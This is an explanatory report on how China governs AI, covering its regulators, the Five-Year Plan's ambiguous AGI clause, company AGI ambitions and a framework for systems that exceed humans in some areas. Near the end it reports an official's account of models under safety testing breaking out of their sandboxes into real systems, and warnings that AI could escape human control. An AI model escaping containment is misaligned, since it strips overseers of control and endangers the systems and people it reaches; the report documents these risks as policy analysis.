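# China's planning for artificial general intelligence and the oversight of systems that exceed humans in some areas

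## Who makes China's AI rules, and how binding they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 calls for exploring paths towards it, while Chinese regulators warn that advanced AI could escape human control. Both positions appear in official documents, which in China range from statutes that courts enforce to essays in Party newspapers. The country has no comprehensive AI law. Several Party and state bodies govern AI through many separate rules, standards, plans and guidance documents, and how binding each one is depends on who issued it and in what form.

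### The bodies that issue the rules

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party sets the direction. *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the annual work plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, commits lawmakers to bring major legislative questions to the Party leadership for instruction. The State Council, China's cabinet, sends bills to the legislature and issues its own administrative regulations. It submitted 60 bills in 2021–2025 and made or revised regulations 165 times, according to the vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, Huanqiu's report of a government press conference.

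The Party and the cabinet also publish texts together. Their October 2026 guidelines contain 19 measures and call for AI monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, among other things. As the US broadcaster VOA pointed out, the guidelines set a direction and leave the standards, enforcement and companies' duties to government agencies.

Of those agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most to AI companies. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in China*, describes it as the lead authority for rulemaking and enforcement. The CAC is also a Party organ under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. This probably helps explain why so many of its AI rules concern content.

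The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, it has a coordinating role in AI policy that Beijing has not made public, and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. More visibly, the NDRC leads "AI+", the programme for spreading AI through the economy, and has considerable influence over computing power and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the early AI plans, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's Central Commission on Science and Technology and has concentrated on strategy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China's position abroad,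 and its current projects include a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 6 November 2026, the legislature ratified the agreement to establish the organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of that day's session.

Agencies' responsibilities overlap, so they often issue rules jointly. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT together issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes trial measures on the ethical review of AI research that MIIT and nine other agencies had issued a month earlier.

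Two other bodies recur in Chinese debates on AI safety, but neither is a regulator. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards and, under the CAC's guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, research centres and ministry-affiliated institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and that its exact relationship to the government is unclear.

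### Eight kinds of document, from most to least binding

Administrative regulations of the State Council, such as its interim rules on drone flights, rank between the first two kinds below.

1. Laws come from the NPC or its Standing Committee. The AI example is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lawmakers added in 2025. Under it the state must support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The legal directory Legal 500, in *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, notes that the article contains no detailed compliance duties, so a company can hardly break it. Breaking a more specific provision of a law can bring penalties or a lawsuit.

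2. Ministerial rules come from the CAC and other agencies, and they carry most of China's concrete duties on AI. The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, by the law firm MoFo's list. Providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people must conduct a security assessment and file both their algorithms and their language models with the CAC, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Regulators can order a provider that ignores these duties to take corrective action.

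3. Mandatory national standards set technical requirements that products must meet. MIIT has published draft standards for humanoid robots. As HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* describes them, a robot would have to identify itself as a machine, ask for explicit confirmation before intimate contact and have a one-click switch that turns off its emotional modes. Nobody has to follow a draft. Once a mandatory standard is in force, China's Standardization Law forbids the sale of products that fail it.

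4. Recommended standards are voluntary, and a company that ignores one breaks no rule unless a contract or a binding regulation refers to it. TC260's practice guide of August 2023 on labelling AI-generated content, which appears in the law firm HSF Kramer's list of Chinese AI documents, is a lighter text of the same voluntary sort.

5. Policy opinions tell officials what to work towards. China's State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the opinions that launched the current AI+ drive, has provincial governments and ministries as its addressees. Among its targets is an adoption rate above 70 per cent for smart devices and agents by 2027, and above 90 per cent by 2030. An official who ignores it has to answer to superiors; a company cannot violate it. The Five-Year Plan works in a similar way but with far more authority, because it shapes budgets and bureaucratic careers.

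6. Non-binding frameworks advise companies and regulators alike. TC260's Safety Framework reached version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), an interview for state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a ruler when they supervise a company. Ignoring it therefore carries no penalty in itself, though it may count against a company that is already in trouble.

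7. Leaders' speeches bind no company, but officials listen for phrases that will return in binding texts. The newsletter aisafetychina (2026), in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, traced the Plan's wording on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response to remarks that President Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025. Rank matters a good deal here. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, stressed that AI must remain under people's control; in November the legislature removed him from the post.

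8. Articles in Party journals carry no legal force at all. One example is a professor's essay on AI and cybersecurity law that *Guangming Daily*, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals, published and the ideological journal *Qiushi* reprinted. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* *in Cybersecurity*, translated it. Such a piece shows which arguments Party editors consider fit to print. A reader who ignores it risks nothing beyond missing a hint.

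A rule's practical influence can differ from its legal force, as it does in the courts. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on how judges should decide disputes over AI. The articles create no new kind of liability. Judges are to apply the Civil Code and other existing laws, and the claimant must show fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) lists what judges weigh in deciding fault, including the system's degree of autonomy, the risks its makers could foresee and the precautions they took. In the law firm's examples, one provider escaped liability because it had warned users clearly of its model's limits, while a search platform lost a defamation case after it set false generated text beside the claimant's photograph.

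A company that has followed the Safety Framework can presumably prove more easily that it took precautions. A November 2026 draft on data rules for AI makes a similar link explicit. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), companies that comply with existing law and take reasonable measures could cite this to reduce or avoid liability, while those whose failure to take such measures causes harm would be liable under existing law. Liability takes effect only after harm has occurred and someone has sued or investigated, which would be late for an AI system that its operators could no longer stop.

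### The missing AI law

China has for years lacked a comprehensive AI law, which would rank above its other AI rules. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a Stanford University discussion of a scholars' draft. The legal guide Chambers notes that earlier legislative plans foresaw a comprehensive, standalone law, but that recent work has turned to promoting the sound development of AI.

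The legislature's 2026 plan lists 34 bills for deliberation, including 15 carried over from earlier sessions and 19 due for a first reading. None of them is an AI law. Legislation on the "healthy development" of AI appears only in a third, preparatory category, alongside legislation on farm support and online abuse. For this category, the Standing Committee asks the responsible bodies to continue research and drafting, and says it will deliberate only as circumstances allow.

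The government has sounded keener than the legislature on passing an AI law. The State Council's 2026 agenda includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up the passage of an AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of accelerating "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and added that China still had no unified national statute on AI.

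Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session, having adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and a decision amending 15 existing laws. Xinhua's account of the session mentions no AI law. On 1 December Chang Tsi & Partners wrote that there was not even a consensus that China needs one.

A dedicated AI law is unlikely before the end of 2026, because the government has published no official draft and Chinese bills usually go through more than one reading. It could still come quickly after that if the Party leadership wanted it, because the Standing Committee's plan allows for adding bills that the leadership calls for. Meanwhile, lawmakers keep adding AI provisions to other laws one at a time, as aisafetychina expected in March. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that they reviewed in August has a chapter on autonomous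 vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which English distinguishes. AI safety usually concerns accidents and systems that behave in ways nobody intended, while security concerns attackers, rival states and, in Chinese usage, the stability of the political order.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". A typical example is in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations panel. It calls on states to uphold the principle of 发展和安全并重, equal weight for development and 安全. "Safety" suggests engineers testing a model before release, while "security" also covers military threats, censorship and dependence on foreign chips. "Security" fits better here because the sentence opens with a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy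 about "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. The choice is harder in the State Council's opinions on AI+, which call for AI that is 安全可控. "Safe and controllable" suggests a machine that its operators can stop, while "secure and controllable" suggests a supply chain that no foreign government can cut.

The compulsory "security assessment" for chatbots and the voluntary "Safety Framework" both have the word 安全 in their Chinese names, which English versions translate in two different ways. According to VOA, Beijing's idea of AI safety includes both systems that escape human control and politically sensitive content. Singer and colleagues found that the tests some CnAISDA members run are just as broad, ranging from outputs that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The number of Chinese rules or tests with 安全 in the title is therefore a poor measure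 of how much attention loss of control receives.

### Other terms

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest concept, and aisafetychina cautions that it need not carry the associations of the English abbreviation. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may only mean today's chatbots.

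A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. An agent (智能体) is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

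Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Oversight is how people learn what a system can do and is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Both aim to make systems behave well, but oversight has to work even when alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

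## What planning for AGI means in Chinese policy

The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 deals with AGI in a single twelve-character clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Some translators render it as "exploring pathways towards AGI", which would mean that the Chinese state has tentatively taken up the goal that leading American laboratories set themselves. Others render it as "exploring development paths for general-purpose AI", which would mean that the state wants more versatile versions of software that Chinese companies already sell. The term 通用人工智能 had already been used in official documents for almost nine years, with varying meanings.

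### The term before the Five-Year Plan

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The research it promotes includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and stresses that the phrase appears only once, in passing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which predates the Five-Year Plan, uses "general artificial intelligence" and treats the phrase as the start of a line of policy that ends in an explicit AGI goal. The phrase can also be read as "general mathematical models and theory of AI", with "general" describing the mathematics. The Jamestown Foundation also cites the 2017 plan's call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities". This is a modest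 property, since even a decent spam filter can handle cases that were not in its training data.

President Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018 and urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of the field. He did not use the term "AGI". The Jamestown Foundation argues that his speech presupposed AGI ambitions, but his words would suit almost any ambitious research programme.

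Firmer evidence comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Its task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. According to the institute's brochure, special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities followed in 2021, and a national key laboratory with 通用人工智能 in its name and a training scheme supported by the education ministry followed in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it called the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city included her in its annual work report. "General-purpose AI" would be a poor translation of the institute's name, because its researchers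 are plainly trying to reproduce human cognition.

The Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) in 2023, in the official summary of a meeting that Xi led. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, followed with an article headlined 重视通用人工智能发展, which Chan translates as "Focusing on General AI Development". The article contrasted 通用 (general) AI with 专用 (specialised) AI, which can only do the particular task its algorithms were made for. Chan concludes that the leadership meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI, but the article supports him less than he suggests. It equates the term with 强人工智能, "strong AI", and describes a system that can reason from one case to another "like a human" and solve new problems creatively, which is close to a definition of AGI. Its example is a less ambitious system that takes in text, images and speech together and draws on relevant experience when it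 meets a new task. Commercial chatbots were doing much of that soon afterwards.

Local governments picked up the term quickly. In May 2023 Beijing published 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, a set of measures to promote the innovative development of 通用人工智能, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "general artificial intelligence" and Chan as "general-purpose AI". The measures include pooling computing power from several cloud providers, building open datasets for training, funding research on large models and applying the results in medicine, finance, government and driving. Chan finds "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeable in the document, which is fair for most of the list. The exception is 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", under which the city proposed work on embodied systems, which act through a physical body such as a robot, and on systems modelled on the brain. Here 通用人工智能 seems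 to mean a goal that large models had not reached and might not reach. The Five-Year Plan's clause uses nearly the same words as this item.

Other places used the label for ordinary industrial promotion. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" application competition in Ulanqab, a data-centre hub, with more than 120 companies taking part. Anhui had a three-year action plan for general AI and a contest with over 300 teams, some of which could win large provincial subsidies if they set up locally. In April 2025, Shanghai issued a more scientific call, whose subfields included embodied, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. The same month, CCID (2025), a research institute for the electronics industry, produced slides on the state of the 通用人工智能 "industry". It measured that industry by the market for large language models, so it evidently used the term for products already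 on sale.

The State Council's opinions on AI+ followed in August 2025 and cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They mention a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces (生产力革命性跃迁) and say China will enter a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会) by 2035. Chan notes that they never refer directly to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless describes their targets as linked to AGI, because it considers the agents and large models they promote to be frontier technology. This is a very loose use of the term, since the adoption targets measure how widely AI is used, and a country could meet them with models no better than those of 2025.

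A similar conflation appears in the Jamestown Foundation's account of a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, MIIT. Officials there called for the coordinated development of general large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones (行业专用大模型). 通用大模型 is the everyday Chinese name for a model like DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, which companies can adapt to many uses, but the Jamestown Foundation infers from the officials' call that AGI had entered national industrial strategy.

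### The Five-Year Plan and the October 2026 guidelines

The legislature approved the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. aisafetychina, the newsletter of Beijing-based Concordia AI, counted 30. Between the two plans, AI moved from one item in a list of frontier sciences to a means of upgrading the whole economy.

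The AGI clause is in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. It ends a sentence that encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (in which many systems act as a group). The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in step (同步发展), and for companies to improve them through use in high-value settings. The chapter then calls for a system to evaluate what models can do.

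Translators again disagreed over how to render the clause. aisafetychina translates it as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute also chose "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI". She argued that the Chinese adjective describes the uses of a tool, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, uses "general artificial intelligence" in its translation but AGI in its title.

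The neighbouring sentence suggests that 通用人工智能 means "AGI". It uses the usual name, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, which already exist. If the two terms meant the same thing, the drafters would be asking researchers to explore the way to something in one sentence and asking companies to roll it out in the next. This evidence is not conclusive, because 发展路径 can also mean the path along which an existing field develops, which a planner could also explore.

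The Plan's verb for AGI is "explore" (探索). Chinese planners choose verbs carefully to signal priority, and this is among the weakest they use. It is also the Plan's verb for spring and autumn school holidays. By contrast, the Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It is also more forceful about AI in general than about AGI, urging faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies. The AGI clause gives no date, budget or lead agency.

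The Plan gives far more space to deployment. It calls for the full implementation of AI+ and for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. It envisages AI in factories, farming, diagnosis, elderly care, schools and government offices, where officials are to introduce large models in a safe and orderly way. It lists embodied AI again among the future industries that should become sources of growth, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The chapter on the armed forces calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The Plan also calls for stronger job creation through AI, and aisafetychina found support for retraining and for monitoring the labour market in several chapters. The planners probably do not expect AI to do most intellectual work by 2030, since they are counting on it to create jobs.

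The safety clauses come two chapters after the AGI clause. One calls for better laws, ethical norms, algorithm filing, transparency management and security assessment, most of which China already had in some form. Another calls for a system to manage risk over the whole life cycle of AI (全生命周期风险管理制度), presumably from design and training to use and withdrawal. It also calls for a risk control system covering safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (安全监测、风险预警、应急响应), the wording that aisafetychina traced to Xi.

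These clauses are useful for overseeing advanced systems, but they are very general. Life-cycle management would matter most if it began before release, since a company can discover a dangerous ability during training, but the Plan does not define the stages or specify who must check what. The only abuses it names in that section are misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information. It does not list loss of control, which Chinese regulators have warned about elsewhere. The Plan also does not make the exploration of AGI conditional on any safeguard. But the safety clauses cover every kind of AI, so they apply regardless of how 通用人工智能 is translated.

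Later documents have kept this balance. The government's 2026 work report, which Premier Li Qiang delivered at the same session, called for faster adoption of agents and, for the first time in such a report, better AI governance. It did not mention AGI. Costigan observed that AGI was included in the five-year plan but was not pressing enough for the one-year plan.

The guidelines that the Party and the cabinet issued on 9 October 2026 are about "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from science and advanced industry. According to Reuters, they call for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and data, national pilot bases for industrial AI, and a wider range of AI phones, computers, connected cars and humanoid robots. Their safety clause follows the Plan's in aiming to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Reuters' account does not mention AGI. The guidelines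 take a new tone on money, warning officials against bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, and saying that those whose blind investment causes major losses will be held accountable.

### Is the state pursuing AGI?

The case that China is planning for AGI rests on three premises: the term 通用人工智能 appears in national plans, national plans steer money and careers, and the term means AI at about the human level. If all three are true, Chinese officials have good reason to put public money into AGI and to build their careers on it.

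Nobody disputes that the term appears in Chinese policy, but it is missing from AI+, the 2026 work report and, as Chan points out, Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's explanation is that Beijing's strategy combines frontier research with wide deployment, and that each supports the other. Deployment earns money and political legitimacy, while research secures technology that no foreign government can withhold. On this view, a document that deals only with deployment would still serve the pursuit of AGI. This is a reasonable account of how a long programme might sustain itself, but it makes the claim that Beijing is pursuing AGI very hard to refute, because no policy on applications, however practical, could count against it.

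The premise about money and careers is true of five-year plans in general. A LessWrong commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* said the main difference from 2017 was that a five-year plan sets top-level priorities, which usually enter the promotion criteria of provincial leaders. But under the Plan's chapter on implementation, the authorities are to assign responsibility and ensure delivery for binding targets and for tasks in public services, the environment and security, while for industrial development they are to create favourable conditions. Exploring AGI most likely counts as industrial development, so governors are unlikely to be denied promotion for failing to do it.

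Provincial plans so far support this. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI plan of a municipality with provincial rank, sets headline targets for 2030 that include a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and the same adoption rate that AI+ sets for the whole country. Local officials can count and report both. The October guidelines add a reason for caution, since an expensive, failed bet on human-level AI would look a lot like blind investment.

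Money could still reach AGI research indirectly. Ben Murphy, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted in the DigiChina forum that the Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose the technical route when they carry out state-funded projects. Several of China's leading AI companies say that their goal is AGI. Charles Sun of Yale pointed out that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that run on Chinese chips. Such support lowers the cost of AGI projects as well as more ordinary AI products, whether or not officials have AGI in mind.

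Most of the published dispute is about whether the term means "human-level AI" or "general-purpose AI". The best evidence for "human-level AI" is BIGAI, whose Chinese name, research programme and national funding all support that reading, together with Beijing's 2023 clause on new paths. CCID's market figures and the Anhui and Inner Mongolia competitions support "general-purpose AI". Chan and Costigan read the national documents as referring to general-purpose AI, while the Jamestown Foundation and Triolo read them as referring to human-level AI. aisafetychina leaves the ambiguity open and calls the Plan's framing "deliberately cautious". Insisting on one translation is probably a mistake, since a vague term lets a ministry fund both brain-inspired research and factory software without saying which it believes in.

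The argument therefore depends on this third premise, but the premise matters less than the two sides suppose, because neither reading of the term implies a race to AGI. If the term means general-purpose AI, the documents give no evidence of an AGI goal, though BIGAI would still exist. If it means AGI, they show that Beijing wants researchers to look for a way to build it, but as a lower priority than machine tools.

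Chan proposes three signs in a government's conduct that it is racing toward AGI. It would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, but Beijing has weighed such imports against the interests of its own chip industry. It would bring computing power under central control, but Beijing's national computing network is a slow project to make better use of scattered data centres, and cloud companies keep control of their own computing power. It would also keep its best models secret, while Beijing promotes open-source releases.

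These signs are better evidence against a crash programme than against a long-term one. A government that expected the contest to last twenty years might well accept weaker chips now to build up its own industry. The Plan also calls for a study of whether to build ultra-large computing clusters, which would be useful for frontier training. Support for open source is even weaker evidence because, as Chorzempa points out, the US government's AI Action Plan also favours open-source models, and American laboratories are racing towards AGI regardless.

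Chan's explanation for Beijing's calm is more persuasive than the signs of that calm. He argues that Chinese officials doubt today's methods will lead to AGI soon and do not believe that whoever gets there first wins everything. They treat AI much as they treated the internet, for which Beijing had an "Internet+" policy in 2015. The LessWrong post suggests instead that the drafters gave AGI half a sentence because they do not understand what it would mean, though doubt about AGI could also explain so short a mention.

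Current evidence suggests that the Chinese state supports AGI research as one line of work among many and puts most of its effort into spreading the use of existing AI. This could change before 2030. The Plan provides for a mid-term evaluation, after which the State Council can propose amendments with the Party leadership's consent. A Chinese or American breakthrough would be an obvious reason to propose them.

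### What the companies say

China's AI companies talk about AGI much more openly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI" (我们目的地是AGI), using the English abbreviation, so the term needs no translation. Chan collected similar statements from others. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said in a podcast in late 2025 or early 2026 that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot after the mission of reaching AGI. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has explained why he expects to reach it with models that combine text, images and sound.

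Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest in a speech in September 2025. He said the industry saw AGI as a certainty, and he called it a starting point for superintelligence, which he described as "capable of iterative self-improvement" (能够自我迭代进化). This is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI, which is then better at developing AI. Wu presented self-improvement as where the technology is heading, and did not say that Alibaba's models were already designing their successors.

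Similar terms can describe something far more ordinary. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report from a think tank under MIIT, opens by claiming that models are leaping to "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) through contact with the real world. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A model can improve this way while engineers still decide what it trains on, how and for how long. Translating both phrases as "self-improvement" would make a state think tank seem to endorse Wu's forecast.

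At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once somebody has shown that it works, and can outdo the original in places. He gave electric cars as an example. His confidence about catching up assumes that being second is not a lasting disadvantage. A company that expected recursive self-improvement to give whoever got there first an unbeatable lead would have little reason to share it. Chinese executives also avoid short timelines. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work in ten to twenty years, whereas Dario Amodei of the American company Anthropic suggested in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI could arrive within one or two years.

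Company statements are weak evidence of what the state wants. The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state regards AGI as attainable, but Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud services and wanted to impress investors. Jamestown also cites the investment firm Shanda, which recruited a Tsinghua professor to build a rival to DeepSeek, as an example of private money following Party priorities, but Shanda may have been responding to DeepSeek's success. Political leaders do stay in contact with these founders. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Li Qiang invited Yan to a meeting weeks after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. These invitations show that the leadership values the companies, but it may not share their goal. So far it has let them talk about AGI without adopting their timetable or, at least in the Plan, setting special conditions on attempts to build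 it.

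## What it means to exceed human intelligence in some areas

An AI system can be hard to oversee without being general. A model that finds software flaws no specialist has noticed is hard for its supervisors to oversee, even if it would run a shop badly. A system has partial superiority if it exceeds the best humans in some areas and falls short of them in others. This is not an official Chinese term, and it applies whether 通用人工智能 is translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A general-purpose product can have partial superiority, and so can a failed attempt at AGI.

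### Level, breadth and autonomy

Level is how capable a system is in one area, compared with people who have the same information and similar time. The system may match an ordinary adult, a working professional or the best experts. Breadth is the number of areas in which the system reaches a given level. Autonomy is how much the system does without people, which depends on how long a task it can finish alone and on the tools and accounts it can use.

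AGI performs at around the human norm across a wide range of areas. Superintelligence covers the same range but performs far above the best people. A system with partial superiority exceeds the best people in at least one area but falls below them in others. Such a system can be an AGI that exceeds the best people in a few areas, or it can be far from AGI.

None of these definitions include autonomy, although it greatly affects how dangerous a system is. The same model can run a chatbot that only produces text or an agent that moves money. Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, said on 1 September 2026 that the risk shifts from harmful content to autonomous action once AI performs tasks instead of answering questions, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

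Chinese state media already distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In the *People's Daily* interview *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the paper's commentator began by contrasting people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence. China Daily's English excerpts, *Superintelligence development* (2026), present Zeng's case for putting safety first. Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" fits a system that is far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another.

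The word "area" needs a limit. Otherwise, a pocket calculator would qualify as exceeding human intelligence in some areas, because it is better than anyone at long division. A sensible limit is to count only fields in which people train for years and others rely on their judgement.

### Four test cases

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. It played better than the best humans, but it could play only Go and had practically no autonomy, since all it could do was choose where to put the next stone. It is a clear case of partial superiority that requires no emergency plan. Later Go programs were even stronger, but in 2023 an American amateur repeatedly beat one of the best of them with an encircling manoeuvre that a human opponent would have noticed. A system can therefore be better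 than humans in an area on average and still have weaknesses in that area.

A model that proves new theorems is harder to classify. Doctoral students prove new theorems every year, so novelty alone does not put a model above the best mathematicians. It would have partial superiority if it regularly solved problems that leading specialists had tried and failed to solve. Even then, it might be strong in one branch of mathematics and ordinary in another. It could work alone for days without being very dangerous in itself, because it produces text that people can examine before they use it.

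A model that finds software flaws faster than specialists raises the question of whether speed counts as superiority. Suppose it finds in an hour what a good specialist would find in a month. Level compares people and machines over a similar amount of time, and a specialist would find very little in an hour, so the model is superior. Its speed has practical consequences, because an attacker who finds a flaw in an hour can exploit it before a defender who needs a month has repaired it. If the model also has the tools to use the flaws it finds, it combines superiority with autonomy, and of the four cases this one should worry an overseer most.

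The last case is an agent that is average at everything but runs in thousands of copies. A single copy is an AGI by definition, but it does not have partial superiority. If the work can be divided, a thousand copies working at human speed could do a person's working year, about 2,000 hours, in two hours. Together they would process more insurance claims than any expert, but they would play Go no better than a single copy. Large companies also combine many average workers, but those workers differ from one another, while identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

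An overseer should assess what a company deploys, including the number of copies, as well as the underlying model. When a company runs many copies, their number is the most important feature of the deployment, and an assessment of one copy would miss it.

### How Chinese officials and advisers put it

Yu Xiaohui, who heads the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that AI has reached a "human-level" or even "superhuman" standard in some fields (在部分领域达到“类人”甚至“超人”的水平). The Party journal *Qiushi* published the article in May 2026.

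The sentence describes the present, but quite loosely. Yu puts both adjectives in quotation marks and does not say there which fields he means or how anyone measured this. He uses the sentence to introduce an account of how fast AI is advancing and why China should apply it more widely. Still, its publication in *Qiushi* suggests that Party editors see nothing improper in calling some AI superhuman.

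Two months earlier, Qi Xiangdong had used similar language as a warning. Qi is a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the government but cannot legislate. As aisafetychina paraphrased him, AI that gains "superhuman" capabilities and permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Permissions matter as well as capabilities, since an AI with superhuman hacking skills but no network connection can do little harm. Qi also chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, and he joined two other delegates from the industry in calling for more use of AI in cyber defence. His commercial interest is a reason not to treat his warning as a neutral official assessment, though it does not make him wrong.

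The Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI does not mention systems that exceed humans. Official warnings of a sudden leap in machine intelligence concern a possible future event, while AI systems can surpass humans gradually, one area at a time.

### Where models are ahead, and how far China trails

Apart from games, Chinese officials point to cybersecurity. Wang said that the most advanced models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Wang also cited incidents in which models under safety testing had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and gained access to real systems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible serious risks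 to China's critical infrastructure.

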